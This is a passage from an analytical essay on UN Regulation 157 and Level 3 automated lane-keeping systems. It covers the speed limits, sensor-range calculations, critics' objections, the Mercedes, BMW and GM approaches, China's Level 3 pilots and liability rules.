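A low speed also makes the original emergency stop more tolerable. Cars in a traffic jam often stop in their lane, whereas drivers on a free-flowing motorway do not expect a stationary car. But the system's speed limit does not apply to other vehicles, so if a jam clears while a driver is ignoring a transition demand, the car will stop in front of accelerating traffic.

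All these quantities rise smoothly with speed, with no threshold at 60 km/h. The physics supports a low limit, but the same argument would also support 50 or 80 km/h.

### What the restriction to divided roads removes

A central barrier prevents most head-on collisions and stops other drivers from turning across the car's path. With pedestrians and cyclists kept off the road, the software rarely has to predict whether someone will step off a kerb. Most of the remaining traffic moves in the same direction, so differences in speed are smaller. Two cars that meet head-on, each travelling at 60 km/h, close at 120 km/h. A car travelling at 60 km/h that runs into one doing 40 km/h closes at only 20 km/h, and there is 1/36 as much energy available to crush the two cars.

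The restriction does not guarantee that a car will never encounter pedestrians or oncoming traffic. When a UN group led by Britain worked on higher speeds in 2021, it had to develop strategies for wrong-way drivers and for pedestrians, the GlobalAutoRegs session reports show. The system also has to identify what kind of road it is on. In January 2019, Spain's delegate asked how an authority could verify that a system would switch on only where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited. Germany's delegate suggested inspecting the system's maps, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Status report of the ACSF informal group* (2019), a page on the group that drafted the regulation. The carmakers' association OICA did not want the UN to regulate maps, which it considered part of each manufacturer's design.

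### Critics who thought the rule too permissive

British insurers were among the strongest opponents of Level 3 under Regulation 157. In August 2020, the UK government asked for evidence on how drivers could use these systems safely, and whether to allow them at up to 70 mph (113 km/h), well above the UN's limit at the time. *Thatcham and ABI urge revision to ALKS strategy* (Butcher, 2020) reported that the Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research, which tests vehicle safety and security, objected. They wanted the government to classify the systems as assisted driving, so that drivers would have to keep watching the road.

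Thatcham described three situations that it thought the systems would handle worse than a competent driver:

- **Debris.** The system might not see an object on the road, and could not change lanes to avoid it. Debris caused 11 serious accidents on UK motorways in 2019.
- **Pedestrians.** Someone getting out of a broken-down car might step into the lane. A human driver would slow down early or move over, but the system had to stay in its lane. Thatcham said pedestrians made up 23% of those killed or seriously injured on motorways in 2019.
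- **Closed lanes.** The system might miss the red X that marks a closed lane, or recognise it and stop underneath it.

Thatcham also said that existing sensors could interpret the road only about 120 metres ahead. At 70 mph, a car covers that distance in just under four seconds, while studies suggested that a driver needs more than 15 seconds to re-engage properly. This comparison is somewhat misleading, because Regulation 157 requires the system, not the driver, to brake for the obstacle. But the sensor range is still a real problem at 70 mph, because braking at 5 m/s² takes 98 metres, which leaves the system 0.7 seconds to recognise the obstacle and react. Thatcham's point about sensors is therefore a good argument for the UN's original speed limit of 60 km/h, from which the same braking takes only 28 metres.

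The Department for Transport's *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* (2021) summarises the 186 responses the government received. Of the 12 insurance companies that responded, nine opposed use at up to 70 mph and none supported it. Vehicle manufacturers wanted the higher speed but preferred to get it by amending the UN regulation. Other supporters called a system limited to 60 km/h too restrictive.

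Other objections applied even at 60 km/h. Asked whether 10 seconds was fast enough to respond to a police vehicle, 44% of respondents said no and 26% said yes. Some critics wanted 12 to 20 seconds so that the driver could take in the situation, while others thought 10 seconds was too slow when the police might be warning of immediate danger. More respondents opposed (45%) than supported (32%) letting drivers do other things while the system was on, which amounts to rejecting Level 3 altogether.

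Many respondents also objected to the car stopping in a live lane. The Department for Transport replied that this was a last resort, and that it expected drivers to ignore a transition demand only if they were incapacitated. The UK government's *Assessment of ALKS against the Monitoring & Control Tests* (2021) proposed to reduce the risk by making drivers legally responsible for responding to the demand. That would do little in the case the department expected, because an incapacitated driver cannot respond.

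The assessment answers many of the other objections by citing the regulation. For example, it answers the worry that the car would hit something a competent driver would avoid by citing the clauses that require the car to avoid such collisions. Those clauses set out what an approved car must be able to do, but the insurers doubted that cars could do it. The government was relying on the approval process to find out whether they could. Many respondents doubted that practical tests would demonstrate overall safety, and one organisation, Assuring Autonomy, pointed out that the regulation did not require any test of the machine learning involved.

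In April 2021 the government said it expected to list cars with these systems as automated. It would list each model separately, so that ministers could consider new evidence first.

The European motorcyclists' federation, FEMA, had worried since 2016 that automated cars might not detect motorcycles. The Dutch authority RDW then tested cars with driver assistance and found that adaptive cruise control responded poorly to motorcycles riding at the edge of a lane. In many of the tests, the driver had to intervene to prevent a collision. In *United Nations will allow automated cars to manoeuvre at higher speeds* (2022), FEMA welcomed the 2022 amendment, which allowed higher speeds, because it required tests with a motorcycle as the target. FEMA remained cautious about fast lane changes.

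Switzerland's accident prevention body, BFU, approved of restricting what drivers may do while the system is on. It complained that the rules leave most of the responsibility for safe use with drivers and require too little of manufacturers.

### Whether evidence or negotiation produced the 60 km/h limit

The drafting group considered technical arguments about speed rather than choosing a limit arbitrarily. The document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatically Commanded Steering Functions* includes a British paper from November 2018 on determining the operating speed, and South Korean papers on safe following distances and emergency manoeuvres. A year later, Germany submitted draft requirements for low-speed systems and Japan submitted requirements "with justifications".

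Below the limit, the rule for cars that cut in uses reaction times given to a hundredth of a second, which suggests that someone modelled or measured them. The minimum gap to the car in front looks more like a convention, because it rises by exactly 0.1 seconds for every 10 km/h, from 1.1 seconds at 10 km/h to 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, at 60 km/h.

The ban on lane changes was largely a result of the timetable. In January 2019, the working party's chair noted a concern that the minimum risk manoeuvre should not automatically end with the car stopped in a live lane. By September, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the working party had agreed that the car could change lanes during that manoeuvre, and that a later supplement could cover this if the drafters ran out of time. They did run out of time, and in February 2020 the working party could not agree to allow these lane changes without rules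 for them, although OICA and the UK still wanted to. The first version therefore made the car stop in its lane, even though almost nobody had argued that this was the safest option.

Regulators still had a reason to limit the speed in 2020, because they had no agreed requirements for higher speeds and didn't adopt any until June 2022. During that work, France's delegate complained that the group had not discussed important details such as tyres, which owners replace during a car's life, sometimes with ones that may grip less well than the originals. The group also had to prevent automated cars from braking in ways that amplify from one car to the next and cause a jam. Allowing 130 km/h in 2020 would have meant approving cars before anyone had settled these points.

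There was also little research on how drivers take over. According to *Compilation of suitable safety indicators for the evaluation of Human-Machine Interaction*, a report in BASt's research series, the institute's earlier projects had not considered explicit criteria for Level 3, because there were no UN technical rules for it. The German testing company DEKRA (2024) still saw a great need for research. In its study with Dresden University of Technology, participants varied in how well they took over, and a secondary task made it harder for them to detect system errors.

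The most likely explanation is that evidence and engineering judgement supported a low speed, and negotiators settled on 60 km/h, the limit Audi had already chosen for itself.

### The safety record of approved cars

There appears to be no published crash rate for the Level 3 cars approved under Regulation 157. Calculating one would require the number of crashes with the system on and the distance customers drove with it on, and neither Mercedes nor BMW seems to have released these figures. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group responsible for the cars' data recorders told the working party in September 2022 that the recorders were mainly meant to monitor overall safety performance, but such monitoring does not help the public unless someone publishes the results.

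Even a crash-free record would prove little. If crashes occur at a rate of r per kilometre, the chance of none in n kilometres is e^(−rn). A fleet must therefore drive about 3/r kilometres without a crash to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r. The table applies this to the earlier illustration of 5,000 cars, which would cover 2.4 million km a year with a traffic-jam system or 60 million km with one that works at all motorway speeds. The human crash rates in the table are also illustrative.

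| Human rate to beat | Crash-free distance needed | Jam system | All motorway speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One injury crash per 10 million km | 30 million km | 12.5 years | 6 months |
| One fatal crash per 500 million km | 1.5 billion km | 625 years | 25 years |

These figures show a weakness in the stepwise approach. The first step is supposed to produce experience that justifies the second, but a system usable only in traffic jams produces very little. The Robot Report wrote that the 2022 amendment built on experience that countries had gained since adopting the original regulation. Little of that experience can have come from approved cars on the road, since Mercedes had begun selling Drive Pilot only a month before the UN vote. Apart from Honda's 100 cars in Japan, regulators had mainly learned from writing the rules and assessing applications.

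Defenders can reply that authorities never intended to rely on crash statistics alone, because assessing the safety case can reveal dangerous faults long before a fleet has driven a billion kilometres. But this also weakens the case for starting slowly, because a carmaker could have prepared the same kind of evidence for a faster system without selling a slow one first.

### Whether safety counts if few people use the system

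A safe system that hardly anyone uses does little for road safety. Preventing all of the ten or so crashes a year in the 5,000-car example would not visibly change national figures. Damm told journalists that automation and driver assistance would become major contributors to safety as more cars had them, so even by the regulators' reasoning the benefit depends on sales. Guichard's claim that a rule can succeed without sales holds only if the rule's purpose is to prevent harm.

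How much harm the limits prevented depends on what carmakers would have sold without them. The speed limit may have saved lives if a company was ready to launch a poorly tested 130 km/h system in 2021, but there is little sign that any was, since neither BMW nor Mercedes was ready to sell such a system. The speed limit therefore probably protected few people, but the industry also lost little because of it.

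A speed limit matters more when a company is less careful, and when the approval authority cannot yet tell careful companies from less careful ones. At the September 2020 session, one participant warned that Level 3 would be a challenge for the technical services and approval authorities. They had never approved such a system under UN rules. Without the limit, they would have had to judge from the manufacturer's own documents whether its software was safe at 130 km/h, which is much harder than checking that a car switches its system off above 60 km/h.

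## What carmakers did when the speed limit was raised

Only one faster Level 3 system went on sale after the 2022 amendment raised the limit from 60 to 130 km/h in January 2023. More would be expected if the 60 km/h limit had been what held Level 3 back. BMW launched Personal Pilot in March 2024 but kept it at 60 km/h. Mercedes won approval for 95 km/h in December 2024, began selling that version in early 2025, and left Drive Pilot out of the renewed S-Class a year later.

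Mercedes-Benz described the updated version as the fastest certified Level 3 system in a standard production car. No carmaker appears to have since gained approval under Regulation 157 for a higher speed. When electrive reported BMW's withdrawal in February 2026, the two German systems were still limited to 60 and 95 km/h.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that carmakers had faster systems ready and only the UN prevented their deployment. Other versions are harder to dismiss because the amendment set conditions on the higher speeds and came two years after the original rule.

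### What the amendment demanded above 60 km/h

Under the amended United Nations regulation, only cars that can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre may exceed the old limit of 60 km/h. If a driver faints in the middle lane at 110 km/h, for example, the car must be able to move to the hard shoulder when that is the safer place to stop. A car limited to 60 km/h may stop where it is.

The condition covers only these emergency lane changes. Overtaking remains optional, so a car could qualify for 130 km/h and still be unable to overtake a slower vehicle.

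For a lane change, the car's sensors must cover at least 9 metres to the side, measured from the car's centreline. On a typical motorway, that reaches most of the way across the second lane over. The car needs this coverage because a driver in that lane may be moving into the same gap.

The amendment also relaxed the requirement to avoid hitting an unobstructed crossing pedestrian, which now applies up to 60 km/h. Above that speed, the system only needs strategies to reduce the chance of a collision.

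Carmakers did not have to use the higher limit. A 60 km/h system without lane changes still qualifies under the amended text, and countries that apply the regulation must, until September 2027, accept approvals issued under the earlier text before September 2023.

### Why the sensors must see 150 metres ahead

The required forward detection range rises from 46 metres at 60 km/h to 150 metres at 130 km/h. Most of that increase is braking distance. By the earlier formula, v²/2a, a car travelling at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) and braking at 5 m/s² needs 36.1² / 10, or about 130 metres, to stop. The remaining 20 metres give the system 0.54 seconds to recognise an obstacle and start braking. The same calculation for other speeds gives:

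| Top speed | Required range | Braking distance | Left for reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 18 m, or 1.1 s |
| 70 km/h | 50 m | 38 m | 12 m, or 0.6 s |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49 m | 11 m, or 0.5 s |
| 95 km/h | 82.5 m | 70 m | 13 m, or 0.5 s |
| 110 km/h | 110 m | 93 m | 17 m, or 0.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 20 m, or 0.5 s |

The regulation lists 75 metres for 90 km/h and 90 metres for 100 km/h, and it requires linear interpolation for speeds between them, such as 95 km/h.

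For speeds above 60 km/h, the drafters evidently allowed about half a second for reaction and rounded the required sensor range. The 46 metres required at 60 km/h, carried over from the original text, leave a larger margin. With a half-second margin, 46 metres would be enough for about 69 km/h, so the first version of the regulation was slightly stricter about forward sensing than the second.

Forward sensor range was probably not what limited Mercedes to 95 km/h. In 2020, Thatcham put the range of existing sensors at 120 metres, and even that would be enough for 115 km/h according to the UN's table.

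All these figures are for roads with good grip. On a slippery road the system must lower its top speed to match the available braking. If a wet surface allowed only 3 m/s², a car with 150 metres of range and the same half-second margin would have to stay below about 103 km/h, but it could keep driving in the rain.

### The limits that Mercedes and BMW declared

Neither company's system could do that. The table compares the amended regulation with the two versions of Drive Pilot and with Personal Pilot.

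| Condition | Regulation 157 since 2023 | Mercedes, first version | Mercedes, second version | BMW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 130 km/h, or 60 without emergency lane changes | 60 km/h | 95 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Rain | Allowed if the system can cope | Excluded | Good weather only | Excluded |
| Temperature | No limit | Not at low temperatures | Above 4 °C | Not below 3 °C |
| Darkness | Allowed if the system can cope | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
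| Lane | Any | No particular lane specified | Right-hand lane | No particular lane specified |
| Vehicle ahead | Not required | Required | Required | No requirement announced |
| Mapped roads | Not required | Required | Required | Live high-definition map |

The limits of the first Mercedes version come from Mercedes-Benz's owner's manual. Those of the second come mainly from *Mercedes-Benz receives approval for highly automated driving up to 95 km/h* (2024) by TÜV Rheinland, which examined the system for the approval. BMWBlog lists BMW's weather limits, and BMW Group described the map and the night-time capability at launch.

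Of the restrictions in the table, the regulation imposed only the speed ceiling and its lane-change condition. It also required a divided road closed to pedestrians and cyclists, but it let carmakers decide how the car would recognise one, and both chose detailed maps. The manufacturers declared the other restrictions themselves. The two companies' opposite decisions about darkness under the same regulation are good evidence of this.

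Some news reports say that Germany's approval authority, the KBA, imposed the limits on the faster Drive Pilot, which works only in daylight and with a vehicle ahead. Mercedes may have chosen those limits itself, since the KBA approves a system only for the conditions that the maker has declared and justified. Mercedes may also have asked for broader approval and been refused. Neither Mercedes nor the KBA has published the negotiations.

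The manual also lists many smaller exclusions. The first Drive Pilot would not work in tunnels or roadworks, with a roof rack fitted, or once it detected an emergency vehicle's siren. BMW's system excluded construction zones and toll plazas, according to BMWBlog. Together, these restrictions meant more interruptions for someone trying to read or work.

### What 95 km/h was worth with those limits

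The need for a vehicle ahead hardly mattered in a traffic jam, where there always is one, but it mattered much more in the flowing traffic that the second version was meant for. The editor of the technology magazine T3 tried that version on a route around Berlin. He found that it needed a vehicle ahead travelling at no more than 95 km/h and returned control to the driver without one. He guessed that Mercedes used the other car's movements as an extra safeguard.

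In the right-hand lane of an autobahn, the vehicle ahead is often a lorry, and heavy lorries are limited to 80 km/h. Following one for 100 km takes 75 minutes, and the driver can look away from the road throughout. Driving the same distance manually at 120 km/h takes 50 minutes. Some people with work to do would gladly arrive 25 minutes later to avoid 50 minutes of driving. This only works if the car can follow a lorry. The manual for the first version rules out following a vehicle that is "too wide", without giving a width.

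The extra speed did make the system considerably more useful. The driver in the earlier example could use a daylight-only 60 km/h system for 8.4 hours a year. Suppose the 95 km/h version raises the share of motorway time at permitted speeds from 10% to 30%, with the same weather and daylight:

150 × 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 25 hours

If Mercedes had also removed the limits on weather and darkness, the total would have been 45 hours. Raising the UN's limit above 130 km/h would have added no hours, because Mercedes had limited Drive Pilot to 95 km/h. Speed still determined much of the feature's value after January 2023, but Mercedes, rather than the UN, was now restricting it.

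### How Mercedes met the lane-change condition

The amended regulation allowed Drive Pilot to reach 95 km/h only if it could change lanes in an emergency. Neither Mercedes's announcement nor TÜV Rheinland's explains how it met this requirement. Mercedes describes a car that brakes to a standstill with its hazard lights on if the driver doesn't respond, and TÜV Rheinland describes an emergency stop that the traffic behind can handle. Both sound like a stop in the lane. According to the manual for the first version, Drive Pilot could not change lanes automatically.

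The restriction to the right-hand lane may explain how the car could meet the condition. A car that is always in that lane could do so just by moving onto the hard shoulder, because the regulation counts that as a lane change.

It would also be much easier to build, because on the hard shoulder the car only has to allow for an unseen vehicle approaching from behind at up to 80 km/h, rather than up to 160 km/h on an ordinary lane. The regulation's formula gives a rearward range of about 64 metres for a car moving right from the middle lane at 95 km/h, but never more than about 27 metres for a move onto the hard shoulder, whatever speed the car has slowed to.

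T3's test drive offers some support. The magazine reported that the new version could leave its lane to make way for an emergency vehicle. The amended regulation allows this only for cars whose front, side and rear sensors can detect whether crossing the line is safe. The same update also let the separate Level 2 system start lane changes by itself, so the car could evidently change lanes with a driver watching.

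T3 also lists a rear camera and lidar among the new version's "new hardware", which seems to contradict Mercedes's statement that existing cars needed no new components. The magazine probably mistook equipment already fitted to Drive Pilot cars for additions, since it reports that owners of those cars would get the higher speed through an over-the-air update.

The hard-shoulder explanation fits the evidence but is an inference. TÜV Rheinland reports that the KBA extended the existing type approval. The regulation lists a request for approval under a later series of amendments as one ground for such an extension, so the KBA presumably checked the lane-change condition along with the other conditions.

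### Whether two years was long enough

The critics first reply that cars take years to develop, so nobody should have expected 130 km/h systems in 2023. The amendment's timetable supports this. The British-led group working on the amendment hoped to finish by September 2021, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That month it reported progress on linking detection range to speed, but still had open points. It still had to settle issues including the lane-change requirements for systems above 60 km/h in its final meetings before the working party's session in May 2022, a month before the vote.

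A carmaker that waited for a settled text could therefore start only in mid-2022. Mercedes got its 95 km/h approval 30 months later. BMW had taken about as long with its lower-speed system. Fortune reported in 2021 that the company had postponed Level 3 in the iX, and the system went on sale 33 months after that postponement. Approval itself takes part of the time. Although the 95 km/h update changed no hardware, it was tested on tracks and public roads, and TÜV Rheinland's report on it ran to almost 150 pages.

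Mercedes had earlier notice of how the rules were likely to change. When the KBA approved the first Drive Pilot in December 2021, DW's *Germany green lights Mercedes-Benz's hands-free design* reported that the authority had yet to decide whether to allow speeds of up to 130 km/h and automatic overtaking. Germany had proposed both to the UN more than a year before.

Development time explains why the first faster system arrived at the end of 2024. It explains much less well why Mercedes expected to need until the end of the decade to reach 130 km/h, seven years after the UN allowed that speed. The higher limit had already been in place for more than a year when T3's editor wrote in 2024 that the biggest restriction on Drive Pilot's speed "has always been regulation".

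If carmakers started developing faster systems only when the law allowed them, the original limit delayed those systems by at most two years, since the UN allowed 60 km/h in January 2021 and 130 km/h in January 2023. Without that delay, Mercedes's schedule would have produced a 130 km/h system around 2028 instead of 2030. Two years is long enough to miss a model generation, but this estimate assumes that governments could have agreed on rules for 130 km/h in 2020, when they had barely begun to write them.

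### Whether the new conditions were a deterrent

A second reply is that the amendment formally raised the limit but made higher speeds too difficult to achieve. The threshold at 60 km/h gives this argument some support. To go from 60 to 70 km/h, a carmaker needed only 4 metres more forward range, but it also needed a complete emergency lane-change capability. BMW's decision to stop at exactly 60 km/h is what one would expect if that extra requirement put carmakers off.

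BMW already had some of the technology, though. Its launch notice for Personal Pilot described sensors covering 360 degrees around the car, and also promoted a Level 2 system in the 5 Series that worked at 130 km/h and changed lanes once the driver had confirmed with a glance. BMW probably lacked enough confidence in the software to let it change lanes with nobody watching. A cautious company would want that confidence before selling a 130 km/h system even if the UN had not required it, since the alternative to changing lanes is stopping in a fast lane. At 70 km/h, the lane-change requirement looks more like a burden that the regulation added.

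The industry did not treat the conditions as unworkable. At the May 2022 session, the carmakers' association OICA welcomed the drafting group's changes and said it had only a few minor points left, according to GlobalAutoRegs. However, OICA represents its members as a whole, and few of them were planning a Level 3 car.

Lane changes have since become harder to use on the roads where these cars were sold. The earlier text capped the assumed speed of undetected traffic at 160 km/h, but parts of the autobahn have no speed limit. A supplement drawn up in 2025 limits regular lane changes to roads where the system can "assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle", according to GlobalAutoRegs. All 37 countries present voted for it.

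For a car changing lanes at 130 km/h, the formula requires about 51 metres of clear road behind if approaching traffic is assumed to be doing 160 km/h. If an undetected car is doing 220 km/h instead, its driver would have to brake at 7.6 m/s² to avoid hitting the car in front, which is close to the limit of a good car on a dry road. A full-speed system that overtakes in Germany therefore needs sensors that reach much farther behind than the formula requires, or has to stay in its lane on stretches without a speed limit. The supplement does not apply this restriction to emergency lane changes, so it would not have prevented a simpler 130 km/h system that never overtakes.

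### Whether early losses had already ended investment

The last reply is that the higher speed limit came too late, because losses on the first Level 3 systems had already discouraged carmakers' boards from funding better ones.

Early sales did not deter Mercedes or BMW from investing in Level 3 driving before the end of 2024. Mercedes had been selling its 60 km/h system for more than two years when it won approval for a faster one, so it had kept paying for development. BMW launched its own 60 km/h system after watching Mercedes sell one for nearly two years. Early sales are a more plausible explanation for what happened in 2026, when both companies had to decide whether to fund new hardware and declined.

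Even so, Mercedes sold the 95 km/h version for only about a year, in one country and on two expensive models. Drivers could use it only by day, in good weather, in one lane and behind another vehicle. Poor sales of that version would be weak evidence about demand for a car that drives itself at 130 km/h at night with an empty road ahead. No carmaker has yet offered such a car under Regulation 157.

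## Level 3 where the regulation does not apply

If Regulation 157 had been the main obstacle to Level 3, carmakers should have sold more Level 3 systems, or ones that work at higher speeds, in countries that do not apply the regulation. The most important of these countries are the United States and China. Japan and South Korea apply it today, but each wrote its own Level 3 rules first, so they provide a more limited test of whether the regulation was the main obstacle.

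### The United States

Under American federal law, carmakers certify their own vehicles against safety standards and do not need type approval. None of those standards caps the speed of an automated driving system. The states decide whether a car with such a system may drive itself on their roads.

Mercedes therefore dealt with the states one at a time and got permission in Nevada and California. The conditions George lists for the American Drive Pilot are close to the German ones. The system worked by day, in clear weather and moderate to heavy traffic, on approved highways with clear lane markings, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h).

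The American speed is similar because Mercedes had developed the system for the UN's 60 km/h limit and then exported it. Engineering a faster one for two states would have made little sense. The American speed is therefore weak evidence of what Mercedes would have built if the UN had never set a limit.

In Drive Pilot's last year of sales, from early 2025, German customers could use it at up to 95 km/h, an increase that required no new components. The American version was still limited to 40 mph (64 km/h), according to WardsAuto's report on the withdrawal, although no UN rule applied there. Mercedes has not explained the difference, but it may not have wanted to go back to state regulators with a car it was about to replace.

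California was also a good place to sell a traffic-jam system, since it is dry and congested and has almost half as many people as Germany. Take the heavy commuter from the earlier example, who spends 300 hours a year on motorways, 30% of them at jam speeds. If the weather is suitable 95% of the time and 70% of the driving is in daylight, the system is usable for

300 × 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 60 hours a year

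At the American price of $2,500 a year, that is about $42 an hour. The driver with 150 motorway hours and few jams, who got 8.4 hours a year from a daylight-only system, would have paid almost $300 an hour. Some S-Class owners in Los Angeles could have found $42 reasonable. Mercedes withdrew the system there anyway, as part of a single decision about what to put into the car for every market.

American carmakers are a more independent test. Philipp Skogstad of Mercedes told George in October 2024 that, as far as he knew from the authorities, nobody else was applying for a Level 3 permit. General Motors and Ford were selling hands-off Level 2 systems instead. General Motors said in October 2025 that it would introduce eyes-off driving in 2028, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an electric SUV. Ford gave the same date in January 2026.

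General Motors sells few cars in Europe, so it had little reason to design around a UN rule. It could have asked California to approve a 100 km/h system in 2021, but chose to sell supervised driving first and plan for eyes-off driving seven years later. GM's choice supports one part of the critics' argument, because a company that was free to choose its speed did not think a traffic-jam system was worth selling. But the choice also undermines the claim that the UN's limit held back faster systems that were otherwise ready.

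Skogstad complained that America had too many regulators. He wanted a single certification for all the states, and asked why a system should work only in California when its owner was driving from Los Angeles to Houston. He said that getting permits state by state also used up development capacity. Regulation 157 offers a common approval in principle, so the lack of such a rule in America was a disadvantage for Mercedes.

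American states have permitted automation more ambitious than Level 3. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. A robotaxi also gets much more use from its equipment than a private car with Drive Pilot. If it works 12 hours a day, it uses its sensors for 4,380 hours a year, while the driver in the earlier German example could use a jam system for 12 hours a year. This gave investors good reason to fund Level 4 fleets rather than Level 3 options for private cars, regardless of the regulations.

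### The two cars that China has permitted

China's industry ministry, known as MIIT, granted its first two Level 3 permits on 15 December 2025. Xinhua's *China grants first Level-3 autonomous driving vehicle permits* (2025) reported that the country had never before allowed such vehicles on public roads. The Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 gave the details:

| | Changan (SC7000AAARBEV) | Arcfox, owned by BAIC (BJ7001A61NBEV) |
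|---|---|---|
| City | Chongqing | Beijing |
| Top speed | 50 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Traffic | Congestion only | No such restriction |
| Lane changes | None | None |
| Roads | The inner ring expressway, Yudu Avenue and other named sections | Named sections of the Beijing–Taipei, Airport North Line and Daxing Airport expressways |

Both cars are electric saloons. Their different speed limits suggest that the ministry judged each system separately rather than applying one national cap. As in Germany, it is not clear how far these limits were chosen by the makers or by the authorities.

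Members of the public cannot buy either car with the function enabled. The terms of the pilot are in *智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南（试行）*, a trial guide that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued with three other ministries in 2023. Only approved organisations may operate the cars, and they may not transfer the registration during the pilot. The cars must carry bold markings on the bodywork to warn other road users. The manufacturer and the operator must ensure the system works only on the designated roads.

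The guide's most restrictive rule concerns the person at the wheel. This "safety operator" must sit in the driver's seat and monitor the car and its surroundings while the system is on. The operator needs at least three years' driving experience, a clean record on drink-driving, and a contract with the organisation that runs the car. The system is designed for Level 3, but the operator must supervise it as a Level 2 driver would, and gets none of the free time that Mercedes and BMW were selling.

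Beijing issued its first Level 3 number plates on 23 December 2025, for three Arcfox cars, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates* (2025). Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported that the Arcfox fleet had covered more than 150,000 km by 16 October 2026. That is about 500 km a day for the whole fleet, and the figure does not separate automated from manual driving. Even if every kilometre had been automated and free of crashes, it would show with 95% confidence only that the system crashes less than once every 50,000 km.

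Guo Shougang, the MIIT official in charge of vehicle manufacturing, said on 22 October that a second batch of pilots was under way, according to 经济参考报's *L3准入试点扩容 多要素推动自动驾驶商业化落地* (2026). In early December, only the original two models were permitted, according to 虎嗅网's *车企“抢跑”L3，责任和保险的账却还没算清* (2026), republished by a Chinese business site. China, where Regulation 157 does not apply, has been slower and stricter than Germany, where private customers could buy a Level 3 car about 16 months after the regulation took effect.

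### Who is liable in China

The guide does not move liability from the driver to the carmaker and its suppliers, although news reports on the permits, including 鉅亨網's, said this would happen. If an Arcfox in the Beijing pilot hits a stationary car while the system is on, the insurer pays first. The operating organisation must have bought at least 5 million yuan (roughly €600,000) of cover for each car. If the damage exceeds the cover, ordinary traffic law determines how much each side owes, and the operating organisation pays the automated car's share. It can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, the software developer or the safety operator, if they were at fault.

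This resembles the German arrangement. In Chongqing, the operating organisation carries Changan's name, so some of the money may stay within one group.

The guide is harsher than German law on evidence and on what happens to the product. After a crash, the manufacturer and the operating organisation must upload video within two hours. The video must start at least 15 seconds before the impact, or when the system came on if that was later. Whoever fails to supply the required information without good reason is responsible for the accident. If the system causes a crash that kills one person or seriously injures three, and the automated car is mainly at fault, the pilot ends and the manufacturer must switch the function off. Under that rule, a company would want to start on a few easy roads.

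Under China's pilot guide, the police normally deal with the safety operator when there is a traffic offence, and pursue others only if they can establish that the system was the cause. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, submitted to the legislature on 25 August 2026, would instead make the manufacturer or importer answer for any offence committed while the system is on. A company that thinks the system had nothing to do with the offence would have to prove it, according to *道路交通安全法拟修订，自动驾驶汽车道路交通安全制度将写入法律* (吴, 2026).

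Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor, told 刘 (2026), in *道路交通安全法首次大修 为自动驾驶划定安全红线*, that the draft would recognise automated cars for the first time in Chinese law at this level. He thought its rule on offences would reassure buyers. That rule determines who is fined, which matters less than who pays for an injury. The draft needs public consultation and further readings before it can become law, according to 财新网's *道交法修订草案新增专章规定 自动驾驶汽车正走进现实* (2026).

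Insurers in China have the same difficulty as those in Germany. According to 虎嗅网, a Beijing court, the city's financial regulator and the national insurance association said in October 2026 that the main obstacles were dividing responsibility between driver and system, obtaining evidence, and recovering money after paying a claim. The draft law would let the police collect data from the car but would not give insurers routine access to it.

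### What Chinese carmakers plan to sell

Chinese carmakers are more enthusiastic about Level 3 than Mercedes or BMW. At the Guangzhou motor show in November 2026, several brands advertised cars built for Level 3, with duplicate brakes, steering and power supplies, although buyers can use them only as Level 2. According to Huxiu (虎嗅网), it is not yet clear what the Level 3 function is worth, because buyers do not know when it will be unlocked or on which roads.

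The companies are also testing at much higher speeds than the pilots allow. BYD, the electric car maker, announced on 2 December 2026 that it had a permit to test Level 3 at 120 km/h and was already doing so with a batch of cars, according to IT之家's *比亚迪获时速120公里L3测试牌照，L3自动驾驶车辆批量上路实测* (2026). Aito, a brand that works with Huawei, says its Level 3 test cars have driven 11 million km. These tests use trained staff, so they show what the companies want to sell but don't establish that the systems are ready.

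A lack of permission is clearly part of what holds these companies back. China's mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). Until then, only the two pilot models may use the function. But the companies' own dates are later than the standard's. Volkswagen's Chinese business hopes to begin deliveries in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, and BYD's head of vehicle technology said in October that Level 3 could arrive in 2028.

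Competition at Level 2 also gives carmakers a reason to advertise Level 3 that has little to do with drivers' free time. According to MIIT, 70.5% of new passenger cars have Level 2 assistance, and BYD offers a version with lidar on its Seagull, a small car that starts at 69,900 yuan (under €10,000). Once every rival has Level 2, carmakers can no longer charge a premium for it, and Level 3 becomes the next way to stand out. Cheap assistance systems may therefore be pushing companies in China towards Level 3, although they made it harder for BMW to sell Level 3 in Germany.

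Investors are another reason. When the first permits came out, shares in a supplier that had won a contract for Changan's Level 3 car rose 44% in a week. An analyst quoted by 虎嗅网 also suggested that companies with longer test records may find it easier to get permits later. That would make early testing worthwhile even for a firm that doubts there is much demand.

Level 3 hardware costs less than its price in Germany might suggest. Jinyuan Securities, a Chinese brokerage, estimates that the extra equipment costs 15,000 to 30,000 yuan a car, or roughly €2,000 to €4,000. This covers backup systems, several times the computing power of a Level 2 car, and three to six lidars instead of one or none. BMW charged €6,000 for its Level 3 option, but that price also had to cover development and validation. Even the lower estimate is a lot for a mass-market Chinese car, and could add a fifth to the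 price of the cheapest Seagull.

At least one Chinese company, XPeng, doesn't think Level 3 is worth the money. Its chairman, He Xiaopeng, said in October that Level 3 makes the system responsible for safety without making the car safer or nicer to use. He expects XPeng to go straight from Level 2 to Level 4.

### Japan and South Korea

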